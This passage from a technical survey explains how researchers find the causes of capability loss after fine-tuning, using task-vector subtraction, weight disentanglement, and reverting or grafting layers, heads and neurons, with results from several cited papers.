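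where θ is the typical angle between the deltas. In terms of the decomposition above, t is the fraction of the average delta's squared norm that belongs to s. On these checkpoints Model Stock stayed very close to the base model and gained only 0.13 points with all 12, which suggests that the deltas point in quite different directions. An average over 16 benchmarks can also hide a large drop on one of them, so Hitit and colleagues have shown that general damage averages out and not that any particular lost capability does.

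Splitting one dataset is a middle option between repeat runs and this mixture. In *Disperse-then-merge* (2024), Fu, Cai and colleagues divide the instruction data into portions, train a model on each, and merge the models to reduce the alignment tax of instruction tuning. Whatever is peculiar to one portion falls into the run-specific part and shrinks, while what all portions teach, such as the format of an answer, remains at full strength. In a soup of runs that differ only in their seeds, the peculiarities of the dataset belong to s and survive. A loss that persists in a soup over seeds but disappears in a merge over portions would therefore suggest that quirks of particular data caused it. A simpler explanation is that each model in the split design trains on fewer examples and may never have moved far enough to lose much. Testing the single-portion models before the merge would show whether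 they had the loss to begin with.

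## Subtracting a task vector

Interpolation shrinks the whole delta, so it cannot test a hypothesis about one part of it, such as that a model forgets facts because fine-tuning made it long-winded. Subtracting a task vector can test this, but only if the vector was trained for that purpose. Researchers use "negation" for three different edits, two of which only produce more points on the line through the base and fine-tuned checkpoints.

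The simplest edit subtracts a share β of a model's own delta:

θ_ft − βτ = θ_0 + τ − βτ = θ_0 + (1 − β)τ

Subtracting a fraction β of the delta is the same as interpolating at α = 1 − β. Subtracting 30% of the delta gives the checkpoint at α = 0.7, and subtracting all of it gives the base model.

Continuing along the same line past the base gives θ_0 − βτ, at α = −β. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* introduced this edit to make a pre-trained model worse at something than it was before any fine-tuning. For instance, to make a language model's text less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a copy on toxic text and subtracted the resulting delta from the original model.

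Going past the base helps little in finding a lost capability. In the earlier one-weight model, moving to x = −β gives a target loss of (1 + β)² and an old-capability loss of β², so both abilities are worse than at the base. In a real model, recall might keep improving beyond α = 0. That would mean the base checkpoint was not at its best for recall, but would not show which part of τ matters.

### Subtracting a suspected cause

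The remaining edit is θ_ft − βv, where v comes from a separate training run meant to produce only the suspected cause. Suppose a model tuned on long worked solutions recalls fewer facts, and the suspected cause is the length of its answers. One could train a copy on wordy answers that teach it nothing new and use the weight change as v. If length is the cause, subtracting v should restore recall of the facts and preserve most of the new problem-solving skill.

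The fine-tuning delta can be written as τ = c + r, where c is the part suspected of causing the capability loss and r is the rest. Subtracting a good approximation of c reduces only c, whereas interpolation shrinks both parts.

The two toy models that interpolation could not distinguish illustrate this. In the two-weight model, x produces the target gain, y only causes damage, and τ = (1, 1). A vector trained on the damage alone would be v = (0, 1). Subtracting βv leaves x at 1 and sets y to 1 − β, so recovery is 1 − (1 − β)² and the model keeps all its target gain. In the one-weight model, every v is a multiple of τ, so subtracting it can only interpolate or extrapolate, and any recovery also reduces the target gain.

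In practice the test goes as follows:

1. Train v on data that contains the suspected behaviour and as little else as possible. Start from the base or the fine-tuned checkpoint, and subtract the starting weights from the final ones.
2. Build θ_ft − βv for several values of β.
3. Score each model on the suspected behaviour, the lost capability, the target task and several unrelated control tasks.
4. Repeat with random vectors of the same length as v, matched layer by layer.

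The best β to report is probably the one that returns the suspected behaviour to its base level, such as the average answer length before fine-tuning. Choosing the β with the best recall would bias the test towards the hypothesis. If answers return to their old length and the control tasks are unharmed, but recall is still poor, that is evidence against length as the cause. If subtracting v doesn't shorten the answers, the hypothesis remains untested.

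### A test with a planted cause

In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) ran most of this procedure on image classifiers they had deliberately corrupted. They trained CLIP's image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with wrong labels on 60% of the training images. Test accuracy was 51.9%, compared with 98.4% for a model trained only on the correctly labelled images.

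To build v, they trained the damaged model further on a small set of new images, all with wrong labels, and took the change in its weights. The model had never seen these images, so v could not simply encode the particular wrong labels it had already memorised. Subtracting v raised accuracy to 91.8%, recovering 86% of the accuracy lost relative to the model trained on correct labels. Subtracting a random vector with the same norm as v in every layer left accuracy at 52.0%.

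The random control shows that the direction of v mattered, because subtracting a random vector of the same size did little harm to CLIP. It did much more harm to networks without pre-training. For a ResNet-18 (a standard image network) trained from scratch with 40% wrong labels, subtracting the random vector reduced accuracy from 60.0% to 9.9%, which is about chance for ten categories. Subtracting v instead raised accuracy to 65.8%, recovering only about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels.

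Mozafari and colleagues also interpolated between the pre-trained CLIP and the damaged model. As α increased, test accuracy rose and then fell, because models along this line fit the correctly labelled images first and the mislabelled ones later. Stopping partway therefore also repairs some of the damage. But many kinds of overtraining would produce a similar curve, so the curve is not specific evidence that wrong labels caused the damage, as the result of subtracting v is.

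A second planted fault came from adding a white patch to the corner of some training images, which taught the model to give one fixed answer whenever the patch appeared. Further training on clean images left this response intact, while subtracting a task vector obtained by training on patched images nearly eliminated it. Subtraction averaged 90.3 on a score that multiplies accuracy on clean images by the share of patched images that did not trigger the fixed answer, compared with 94.5 for models trained without the patch and 0 for further clean training.

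The result was weaker when Mozafari and colleagues had to guess the cause of the lost accuracy. Clothing1M is a collection of clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors, which probably follow some pattern, but they built v from uniformly random errors. Subtracting v raised accuracy from 66.4% to 69.3%, while brief training on correctly labelled images reached 71.6%. A small recovery may therefore mean that v approximates the cause poorly, so it is not strong evidence that the cause is absent.

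Two further checks help with interpreting a large recovery. One is the cosine similarity between v and τ, since subtracting a vector that points partly along τ also interpolates towards the base. The share of τ that it removes is

β (v · τ) / ‖τ‖²

If v is half as long as τ and their cosine is 0.4, subtracting v once removes a fifth of τ. The edited model should therefore do better than the interpolated model at α = 0.8. Mozafari and colleagues report cosines between their own task vectors.

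The other check is to add v to the base model. If v contains the cause of the loss, adding it should produce the loss without the original fine-tuning. If it doesn't, subtraction may have helped for an unrelated reason. For instance, shorter answers could improve a recall score even in a model that fine-tuning never made wordy.

### Weight disentanglement

The test assumes that subtracting v weakens the suspected behaviour and leaves everything else alone. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, gave this assumption a precise form, which they call weight disentanglement. Each task i has its own set of inputs D_i, and the sets do not overlap. For any mixture of task vectors, the model's output f must satisfy

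f(x; θ_0 + Σ α_t τ_t) = f(x; θ_0 + α_i τ_i) if x is in D_i

f(x; θ_0 + Σ α_t τ_t) = f(x; θ_0) if x is in none of the sets

Each vector must change the model's outputs only on inputs from its own task. This requirement does not guarantee that the new outputs are good.

To measure how far a model falls short of disentanglement, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues add the vectors for two tasks to it. For each task, they count the inputs on which its prediction differs from that of a model with only that task's vector. In CLIP, this error is small near the pre-trained weights and rises when the coefficients exceed 1. It is not small in networks with random weights, so they conclude that disentanglement develops during pre-training. This fits Mozafari and colleagues' finding that subtraction repaired pre-trained ResNets better than those trained from scratch.

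Without disentanglement, subtraction can lead to two opposite errors. Suppose subtracting a verbosity vector v restores 10 points of recall but also damages the model in some other way that lowers recall by 10 points. Recall doesn't change, and the experimenter wrongly rules out verbosity. The experimenter could also wrongly blame verbosity when recall improves. The vector may have changed how the model processes questions, and undoing that change may be the reason recall returns.

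Even perfect disentanglement would not be enough for many tests of lost capabilities. It is defined for tasks with separate inputs, such as photographs of cars and handwritten digits, whereas verbosity and recall concern the same questions. Those questions belong to v's own task, so the definition does not limit how subtracting v may change the answers to them. The test works only if subtraction shortens an answer without otherwise changing its content. The same problem arises for refusals if v comes from training on both harmful and harmless requests.

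One might expect disentanglement to hold because fine-tuning makes small changes, to which the network responds almost linearly. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by replacing CLIP with its first-order approximation around the pre-trained weights and applying the same task vectors. Accuracy on the fine-tuned tasks fell well below that of the real network, so fine-tuning had not stayed in the linear range. Yet the approximation was better at negation. They used a benchmark from Ilharco and colleagues, which subtracts the vector for one of eight image tasks from the pre-trained model. The strength is the one that lowers accuracy on that task most while keeping at least 95% of the original accuracy on ImageNet. These are the averages for their smallest CLIP model:

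| Model | Targeted task | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Before subtraction | 48.4% | 63.4% |
| Ordinary network and vector | 24.0% | 60.7% |
| Linear approximation, ordinary vector | 14.8% | 60.3% |
| Linear approximation, vector trained on it | 10.9% | 60.8% |

Subtraction reduced accuracy on the targeted task much more in the linear versions, with about the same loss of ImageNet accuracy. Some of the side effects of ordinary subtraction therefore seem to come from the network's nonlinear response.

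### Training a cleaner vector

In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) try to explain where disentanglement comes from. To first order, subtracting βv changes the output on an input x by −βv · ∇f(x), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, so the output stays the same if v is perpendicular to that gradient. They prove that this happens when two tasks rely on different features, meaning different columns of each weight matrix, because training on one task then moves only columns that the other task ignores. In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) derive the same disentanglement condition from a theory of transformers with very wide layers.

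Real tasks often share features, so the product is usually not zero. Liu and colleagues therefore change the fine-tuning with a method called OrthoReg, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ Σ ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

The sum runs over the layers, ΔW is the change in a layer's weight matrix, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes the columns of each ΔW to be perpendicular to one another and to have length 1. According to the paper's analysis, this limits the length of a task vector and makes the vectors of different tasks nearly perpendicular.

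The improvement on the negation benchmark varied considerably across models and fine-tuning methods. With ordinary fine-tuning of the smallest CLIP model, the penalty lowered accuracy on the targeted task from 25.1% to 18.6% and left ImageNet accuracy about the same. On the two larger models, it lowered target accuracy by only 0.8 and 1.8 points. The penalty helped most when only the attention weights of the largest model were trained, lowering target accuracy from 24.9% to 14.7% and ImageNet accuracy by one point. The penalty made almost no difference to two of the three models trained in linearised form, which were already forgetting more than the others.

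An experimenter can use OrthoReg when training v, but it doesn't help with the delta under study, because repeating the original fine-tuning with a penalty would produce a different delta, possibly with a different loss.

### How much else subtraction damages

The 95% rule limits the damage to ImageNet in advance, so good ImageNet scores on this benchmark are partly a result of the rule. Later work such as *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025), which also covers T5 language models, uses the same rule. Testing on a single control task can badly understate the damage. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) subtracted ordinary task vectors from four CLIP-style models. Accuracy on the targeted task fell from 58.3% to 28.2%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 1.6 points, but accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, fell by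 13.4.

Park and Cho's own method works differently. It records how fine-tuning changed the similarity between images and captions, and then builds a linear map that reproduces this change in the last layer of another model. Subtracting this map at increasing strengths gave the following accuracies:

| Strength | Removed task | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.3% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
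| 0.5 | 36.2% | 76.0% | 69.3% |
| 1 | 25.4% | 71.9% | 63.1% |
| 2 | 15.4% | 58.9% | 47.0% |
| 4 | 7.3% | 34.2% | 21.6% |

Raising the strength from 0 to 0.5 lowered the score on the targeted task by 22 points and on each control by one or two. Going from 2 to 4 lowered the targeted score by another 8 points and each control by about 25. These figures are specific to this method and may not hold for vectors that span all the layers, but the pattern is a good reason to test several strengths. A test of a suspected cause also seldom needs high strengths, where the controls lose the most, because it only has to return the behaviour to its base level.

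The least encouraging evidence comes from robot control. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a model that controls a simulated robot arm using camera images and written instructions. The model had learned ten skills, such as opening a drawer or putting a bowl on a stove. For each skill, they fine-tuned a single-skill model, subtracted its task vector from the ten-skill model at β = 1, and then tested all ten skills.

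For five skills, success on the targeted skill fell to 15% or less, while the other skills kept an average of 58% of their original success rate. Subtraction did not remove three other skills, and the robot still succeeded at two of them every time. For the last two, the robot lost every skill. Wang and colleagues then chose a subtraction strength for each of the five most responsive skills and tested them from new starting positions. The robot failed all 20 attempts at each targeted skill. The other skills kept between 4% and 78% of their success, depending on the vector, with an average of 52%.

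They also looked, in five pairs of skills, for a subtraction strength that reduced success on one skill to 20% or less and left the other at 50% or more. They found one for two of the pairs. Subtracting the vector for pushing a plate to the front of the stove left the robot fully able to put a bowl on the cabinet but cut its success rate at putting cream cheese in a bowl to 5%. How selective a vector is therefore depends heavily on which other skill one checks.

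The useful range of strengths can also be narrow. These are the results for the vector for opening the middle drawer, with three other skills as controls:

| β | Opening the drawer | Average of three other skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 83% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 75% |
| 1 | 0% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 0% |

Testing only β = 1 would have shown about half the control performance reached at β = 0.75. The right strength also depended on the training run. Wang and colleagues trained the drawer model three times with the same settings, and subtracting the three vectors at β = 1 left success rates of 0%, 70% and 5%. Training v more than once is therefore worthwhile before concluding that a suspected cause has no effect.

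Random vectors also reduced performance here. One with the same norm as the drawer vector reduced success at opening the drawer only from 100% to 75%, so the direction of the drawer vector mattered. But the same random vector reduced success at another skill, opening the top drawer and putting a bowl inside, from 95% to 40%. Some of the collateral damage from a task vector may therefore be what any weight change of that size would cause, so the control tasks need the random comparison as much as the targeted behaviour does.

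Small cosines between the task vectors did not prevent subtraction from harming other skills. The average cosine among the ten skills was 0.011. In other groups of robot tasks the cosines were also close to zero, yet the average success of the untargeted skills ranged from 6% to 62%. This fits poorly with Liu and colleagues' argument, which assumes that the gradient on a task's inputs points roughly along that task's vector. If it doesn't, subtracting v can change the model's behaviour on another skill even when v is perpendicular to that skill's task vector. A cosine can show to what extent subtracting v amounts to interpolation, but the side effects have to be measured.

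Testing several suspected causes at once would be even harder. When Wang and colleagues subtracted two skill vectors together, scaling them down to keep the total change about the same size, average success on the remaining skills fell to 10%, and with three or more vectors it fell to zero. To test both verbosity and refusal training as causes, it is probably better to subtract each vector from a separate copy of the fine-tuned model.

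Subtraction also seems to have suppressed the drawer skill without deleting it. After 250 steps of retraining, the edited model opened the drawer in 85% of attempts, while a model that had never learned the skill still failed every time. This is not a serious problem for a test of causes, because subtracting v only has to suppress the suspected behaviour long enough to measure the lost capability. It would matter to someone who wanted to release the edited model as a permanent repair.

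These experiments used simulated robots, and the full comparison of ten skills comes from one training run. In robot control, a small error changes the next camera image and can grow into a failure. Language models have a similar problem when they write long answers, since each new token depends on the ones before it. Control tasks for a language model should therefore include some long generated answers, which may break down after an edit that leaves multiple-choice scores unchanged.

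## Restoring single layers and components

Unlike subtracting a task vector, restoring parts of the network does not require a suspected cause. An experimenter can set each layer in turn back to its base values and check whether the lost capability returns.

One can revert any part of the network in the fine-tuned model, or graft its change into the base model, which is also called retention. Let C be the part, such as one layer or all the attention weights, and let τ_C be the delta with every entry outside C set to zero:

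reversion of C = θ_ft − τ_C

retention of C = θ_0 + τ_C

Suppose the fine-tuned model has lost recall. If resetting C to its base values restores recall, the change in C was necessary for the loss, because the rest of the delta does not suppress recall on its own. If applying only the change in C to the base model breaks recall, that change was sufficient for the loss.

A full sweep goes as follows:

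1. Score the base and fine-tuned models on the lost capability, the target task and ordinary text.
2. Revert one layer of the fine-tuned model, run the same tests, and repeat for every layer.
3. Graft one layer's change into the base model, run the same tests, and repeat for every layer.
4. Repeat both edits with blocks of neighbouring layers, and with random sets of weights of the same size.

For a reversion one reports recovery, as before. The matching figure for a graft is the share of the loss that it reproduces:

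loss reproduced = (base − grafted) / (base − fine-tuned)

Grafting C gives the same model as reverting everything except C, so the loss that C reproduces and the recovery from reverting everything else add up to 100%. The results of grafting C and reverting C need not add up this way, because the first model is almost entirely base and the second almost entirely fine-tuned. A 32-layer network has over four billion mixtures of base and fine-tuned layers, and grafting and reverting each layer on its own tests 64 of them.

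### Why single-layer recoveries need not add up to 100%

Suppose fine-tuning changed only two layers, A and B, and recall fell from 60% to 40%. The two changes could combine in several ways:

| Layer A | Layer B | Either change breaks recall | Only both together break it | Each does half the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fine-tuned | Base | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 40% | 60% | 50% |
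| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 40% | 40% | 40% |

If either change is enough by itself to break recall, reverting only layer A or only layer B recovers nothing, because the other change is still there. Both recoveries are 0%, and an experimenter who stops there might wrongly conclude that neither layer matters. If the damage requires both changes, reverting either layer restores recall completely, and the two recoveries add up to 200%. They add up to 100% only when the effects are additive.

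The example adapts one that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give for activations in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. They describe an AND gate, which works only if both of its inputs work, and an OR gate, which works if at least one does. Restoring clean activations one at a time finds both inputs of the OR gate but neither input of the AND gate, and corrupting them one at a time does the reverse. In real transformers, a head that depends on an earlier head behaves like an AND gate, and a backup head that takes over when another fails behaves like an OR gate. Backups are usually incomplete, though. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which they made up for about 70% of the missing signal, which leaves a detectable effect.

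*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) classifies connections in a network by comparing the results of the two procedures. The same comparison works for changes in weights:

| | Grafting the layer reproduces the loss | Grafting the layer does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Reverting it restores the ability** | The change does damage by itself, and the rest of the delta does not replace it | The change does damage only together with others |
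| **Reverting it does nothing** | The change does damage, but others can do the same damage | The change is irrelevant, or belongs to a larger group |

The last cell shows a gap in the method. Suppose three layers changed, and any two changes together break recall. Reverting one layer leaves two changes in place, so recall stays broken. Grafting one layer introduces only one change, so recall stays intact. Single-layer tests in both directions therefore show no effect, although these three layers cause the entire loss. Only edits to several layers at once would reveal them.

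Restoring layers cumulatively has a different problem, which is that the result can depend on the order. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a greedy search that restores one part, leaves it restored if nothing changes, and moves on. If fine-tuning changed parts A and B, and either change is enough to break recall, restoring A does nothing, and restoring B after it brings recall back completely. B then appears responsible for the whole loss, although it would have appeared to play no part if the search had restored it first.

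*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises the related habit of calling a set of components "the" mechanism after showing only that intervening on it changes the output, when other sets may do equally well. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* proves, for a simplified block, that patching a component and removing it can give completely different results. The effect of patching depends on how much the component's signal differs between two inputs, while the effect of removal depends on how strong the signal is on one input, and neither quantity limits the other.

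### Sparse grafts and memorised labels

Early work on grafting looked for the smallest part of a delta sufficient for a new skill. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on 13 tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. They then used gradient descent to find a mask of zeros and ones that selected which weights should take their fine-tuned values for the grafted model to do well on the task. Grafting fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01% of the total, recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

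Grafts of that size made from the weights that had moved furthest, or from random weights, performed much worse. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a weight's effect depends on sensitivity as well as distance. Discarding nearly all of the delta also improved calibration. On single-sentence tasks with 4,096 training examples per class, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy shrank from 7.5 to 2.5 points, while average accuracy fell from 92% to 91.3%.

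These tiny grafts are weaker evidence about location than they may seem. The search uses labelled examples to choose among a vast number of subsets, so it is itself a form of training. It shows that a small sufficient set exists, but not that the fine-tuned model depends on that set, since many others might work too. The result also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Models tuned with plain gradient descent had good sparse grafts, but models tuned with AdamW, a very common choice for language models, had them only when Panigrahi and colleagues penalised the total movement of the weights.

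*Localize-and-Stitch* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024) simplified the search and found that 1% of the weights could recover 99% of fine-tuned performance. Most of the chosen weights were in the LayerNorms, small sets of numbers that rescale the signal before each attention or feed-forward block.

Removing something that a model has learned can require changing much more of the network. For each of 12 classification tasks, Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, gave 15% of the training examples a wrong label and tuned four small 12-layer language models until they had memorised nearly all of the mislabelled examples. For each model, they trained a second one with the same random seed and the correct labels, and swapped layers between the two. If a swap changes the answers on the mislabelled examples but not on the others, the swapped layers probably mattered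 for the memorisation.

For most combinations of model and task, changing even the most influential layer undid less than 15% of the memorisation. In two cases that Dankers and Titov examined closely, the OPT model tuned on textual entailment and on film reviews, undoing all of the memorisation required changing 7 to 10 of the 12 layers.

They also tested whether the method could find memorisation concentrated in a few layers. They trained only two known layers on the mislabelled task and the whole network on a different task. Swapping identified the right layers almost every time. The poor single-layer results on the ordinary models are therefore good evidence that the memorisation was spread out, though this planted case suits a layer-by-layer method unusually well.

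Early layers generally mattered more than late ones. Replacing the bottom six layers stopped the mislabelled examples from moving towards the wrong class on every task, while replacing the top six did so on only a few. Dankers and Titov attribute this to a gradual process in which each layer moves an example a little further towards its false label, so replacing early layers intervenes before the example has moved far. They analysed the mislabelled examples only as a group, so individual examples may depend on fewer layers.

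Restoring a layer from the base checkpoint removes the layer's share of the target skill along with the harmful change. Taking the layer from a sibling instead can preserve the skill, because the sibling has also learned the task. On average, the mixed models made errors on only 0.3% of the correctly labelled examples. To test a suspected cause such as long answers, one could train a sibling on the same tasks with short answers and take layers from it. This requires a second training run, and it works only if the two models' layers are still compatible.

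### A gain that several parts can produce

In *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, Liao, Bao and Cao (2026) pair the two edits more carefully than any other work so far. They study a gain in an image model, not a loss in a language model, so "necessary" and "sufficient" here refer to the improvement from fine-tuning. They tuned the last six blocks of CLIP's image network and kept the text side fixed, in five settings: 13 kinds of synthetic financial chart, flowers, satellite photographs (EuroSAT), aircraft, and flowers again with a smaller network.

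They divided each block's changes by function. In an attention head, the query and key weights (QK) determine which positions the head reads from, and the value and output weights (VO) determine what it copies. The feed-forward block, or MLP, is the remaining large part. The costs below are in points of accuracy, and the other columns give the share of the whole gain that one group brings to the base model by itself:

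| Setting | Base | Fine-tuned | Cost of reverting VO | Gain from VO alone | Cost of reverting MLP | Gain from MLP alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 13.6% | 98.5% | 0.0 | 81% | 1.4 | 99% |
| Flowers | 78.7% | 99.0% | 1.5 | 55% | 5.0 | 86% |
| EuroSAT | 47.0% | 97.7% | 1.0 | 87% | 2.4 | 96% |
| Aircraft | 31.1% | 74.3% | 6.1 | 43% | 12.7 | 68% |
| Flowers, smaller network | 69.7% | 97.4% | 3.0 | 44% | 12.4 | 81% |

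On charts, reverting the VO changes did not lower accuracy, but applying only those changes to the base model raised its accuracy from 13.6% to 82.2%. Someone who ran only the reversion would have concluded that fine-tuning the VO weights was pointless. On aircraft, a harder task where the fine-tuned model was far from perfect, each group alone recovered less, and reverting VO or MLP lowered accuracy by 6.1 and 12.7 points respectively. The changes in one group could make up for the loss of another much less than they could on charts.

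Liao and colleagues had predicted that reverting VO would cost at most 5 points, that VO alone would recover at most 25% of the gain, and that MLP alone would recover at least 50%. VO recovered more than 25% in all five settings, and they acknowledge that the 25% prediction failed. They designed several of the later analyses, including the random subsets described below, after seeing the accuracy results.

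They also counted the pictures that the base model got wrong but both the VO-only and MLP-only models got right. These made up 79% of the base model's errors on charts and 81% on EuroSAT, but only 25% on Aircraft. The two groups of changes can thus fix many of the same mistakes. On charts, though, each model corrects most of the errors, so the overlap is only two percentage points higher than it would be if their corrections were independent.

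Part of the apparent redundancy comes from measuring accuracy. A picture counts as correct once the right label is ahead of its closest rival, however narrowly. The size of that lead, the margin, shows contributions that accuracy hides. On charts, reverting VO reduced the average margin from 7.58 to 6.06 without changing accuracy, and it reduced the margin in the other four settings too. Adding up the gains from VO, QK and MLP alone makes the difference clear:

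| Setting | Sum of shares, accuracy | Sum of shares, margin |
|---|---|---|
| Charts | 213% | 112% |
| Flowers | 161% | 96% |
| EuroSAT | 218% | 93% |
| Aircraft | 130% | 84% |
| Flowers, smaller network | 138% | 96% |

The effects of the groups of changes are close to additive when measured by the margin. Each group seems to raise the right label's score partway, and on the easier tasks that is often enough to make it the top answer. A test of lost recall should therefore record the log-probability of the correct answer as well as the number of correct answers. Otherwise, reverting a layer could bring the log-probability of every correct answer halfway back to its original value and still show zero recovery.

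For each setting, Liao and colleagues grafted ten random subsets of weights as controls. Each subset had the same number of weights from each layer as the VO group, a sixth of the total. The VO weights restored more than all ten subsets in every setting. On Aircraft, they restored 50% of the improvement in loss, compared with 28% for the average random subset. The choice of weights clearly mattered, although the subsets were not matched to the VO group on how far the weights had moved.

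The random subsets contained only a sixth of the delta but still recovered between 26% and 61% of the improvement. The earlier discussion of interpolation helps explain this. To first order, a random sixth of the changes has on average a sixth of the full effect, so the graft resembles an interpolated model at α = 1/6. In the one-weight model with squared losses, that α keeps 31% of the target gain. Three of the five random averages are close to this value, between 26% and 34%.

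Liao and colleagues first tried to interpret the delta with an existing method that matches directions in a head's VO weights with words. After training on charts, 41 of the 96 heads contained a direction that matched a financial term. No head did after training on the same images with generic text labels. Removing 56 of these directions from the fully tuned model lowered accuracy by only 2.9 points. Removing such directions from the VO-only model lowered it by about 31 points more than random removals did, or 37% of the whole gain. The effect of an edit thus depended heavily on whether the MLP changes were present to compensate. The comparison is inexact because the procedure differed slightly between the two models and also removed some of what the heads had learned before fine-tuning.

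Grafting the LayerNorm changes alone recovered none of the gain, whereas He and colleagues found most of their selected weights in LayerNorm. The two results need not conflict, since they come from different models and different ways of choosing weights, but they are a reason not to assume that components important in one setting are important in another. Liao and colleagues' results cover one model family and one training recipe.

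If a lost capability had the same structure as the gain on charts, reverting only the attention changes or only the feed-forward changes would not restore it, and grafting either group of changes into the base model would break it. Researchers would need both tests, reverting and grafting, to see that either group alone is enough to cause the loss and that a repair has to cover both.

### Single heads and neurons

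Weight Patching, the method Sun and colleagues used to trace instruction following in Llama models, is a retention test on components smaller than a layer, namely single attention heads and single neurons in feed-forward blocks.

To restore a head, Sun and colleagues copy its query and output weights but leave the keys and values, because several heads may share them. To restore a neuron, they copy both sets of incoming weights (gate and up), which determine how strongly it responds, and its outgoing weights (down), which carry its response onward.

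They measure success by an internal score, since one head seldom changes a whole written answer enough to notice. They build the score as follows:

1. Run the tuned model on prompts with an instruction, such as to answer in capital letters, and on the same prompts without it.
2. Average the difference between the internal states at one position. This gives a direction v that stands for the instruction.
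3. Find the layer where adding v to the base model's internal state best makes it follow the instruction.
4. Score any edited model by the similarity F between its internal state at that layer and v.

The effect of a unit c is the share of the gap that its weights close, averaged over prompts:

E(c) = [ F(base with c's tuned weights) − F(base) ] / [ F(tuned) − F(base) ]

A model has hundreds of heads or more, and hundreds of thousands of neurons. Copying them one at a time took about 25 hours for a model with 3 billion weights and about 20 days for one with 13 billion. The shortcut replaces the numerator with the first-order sum given earlier, here with a plus sign and with the sensitivities taken at the base weights. It uses the same gradients for every unit, so the neuron analysis takes 6 seconds for the smaller model and 28 for the larger. The shortcut is less accurate than the exact method.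 The two agree on about two thirds of the 20 most important heads, and on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the smallest model and 49% in the largest. The shortcut is useful for drawing up a shortlist, but in the largest model that list would miss about half of the important neurons.

The exact tests support the sequence described earlier, from shallow layers through middle heads to later layers, with the shallow and late parts made up mostly of neurons. Sun and colleagues checked this by removing and restoring groups of units. Disabling a few of the middle heads that activation patching ranked highest badly damaged instruction following, but restoring those heads alone recovered little of it. The shallow neurons that Weight Patching ranked highest had strong effects in both tests.

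Disabling a fairly small set of those shallow neurons made performance collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. The effects of the later neurons were more additive. Testing units one at a time is therefore more likely to underestimate the early part of the process than the late part.

Because an internal score can rise without any improvement in what the model writes, Sun and colleagues also restored the top 5% of heads and neurons together. This brought back a substantial part of the model's ability to follow instructions in its answers. The method worked for only six kinds of instruction, because the others did not give a strong enough direction v, and the most important units differed from one kind to another. To study a lost capability, one would instead copy base weights into the fine-tuned model. This requires an internal direction that reliably tracks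 the lost ability, and such a direction may not exist for recall of thousands of unrelated facts.

A delta can be divided by position in the prompt as well as by location in the network. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) uses fine-tuned weights for some words of the prompt and base weights for the rest. The fine-tuning had taught four language models invented facts about which actors appeared together in which films. Using the tuned weights only for the first actor's name and the last word before the answer gave nearly the full fine-tuned performance, while using them only for all the other words gave almost none of it.

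For some models and sentence types, either place alone was enough. The model could attach the new fact to the name as it read it, or look the fact up just before answering. This is the either-or structure of the two-layer example in a real language model. Models with mixed weights sometimes put most of the probability on common words like "the", so Nief and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the five most likely next tokens. A test that accepted only the top token would have missed some of the knowledge.

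### Restoring layers to repair a loss

Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, tried to recover the variety of answers that language models lose in chat training by reverting one block of neighbouring layers to its pre-trained values. When asked many times for a US national park, the tuned Llama nearly always answers Yellowstone. The pre-trained model gives more varied answers but follows instructions poorly.

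They chose the block using an easily scored task, in which prompts ask for a random number or letter from a given range, such as 0 to 5. They measured quality by the probability that the model assigns to valid answers, and diversity by the entropy over those answers, which is highest when all are equally likely. They tried every block of neighbouring layers and chose the one with the highest diversity among those that kept at least 90% of the tuned model's quality. This search takes half an hour to an hour on one GPU.

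Counting from zero, the search chose layers 12 to 17 of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B and 17 to 27 of 42 for Gemma-2-9B. Zhang and colleagues then tested the repaired models on different tasks, so the random-number prompts could not flatter the result. One was a set of 40 questions with many correct answers, each asked 128 times. Coverage is the share of the possible correct answers that a model gave at least once, and precision is the share of its answers that were correct:

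| Layers restored | Llama coverage | Llama precision | Gemma coverage | Gemma precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 98.6% | 9.6% | 99.4% |
| Chosen block | 46.1% | 96.8% | 30.7% | 97.8% |
| Same number, start of network | 20.1% | 97.0% | 9.4% | 99.2% |
| Same number, end of network | 27.4% | 90.1% | 23.0% | 95.1% |
| All layers partly, by averaging | 28.5% | 98.1% | 12.1% | 99.3% |

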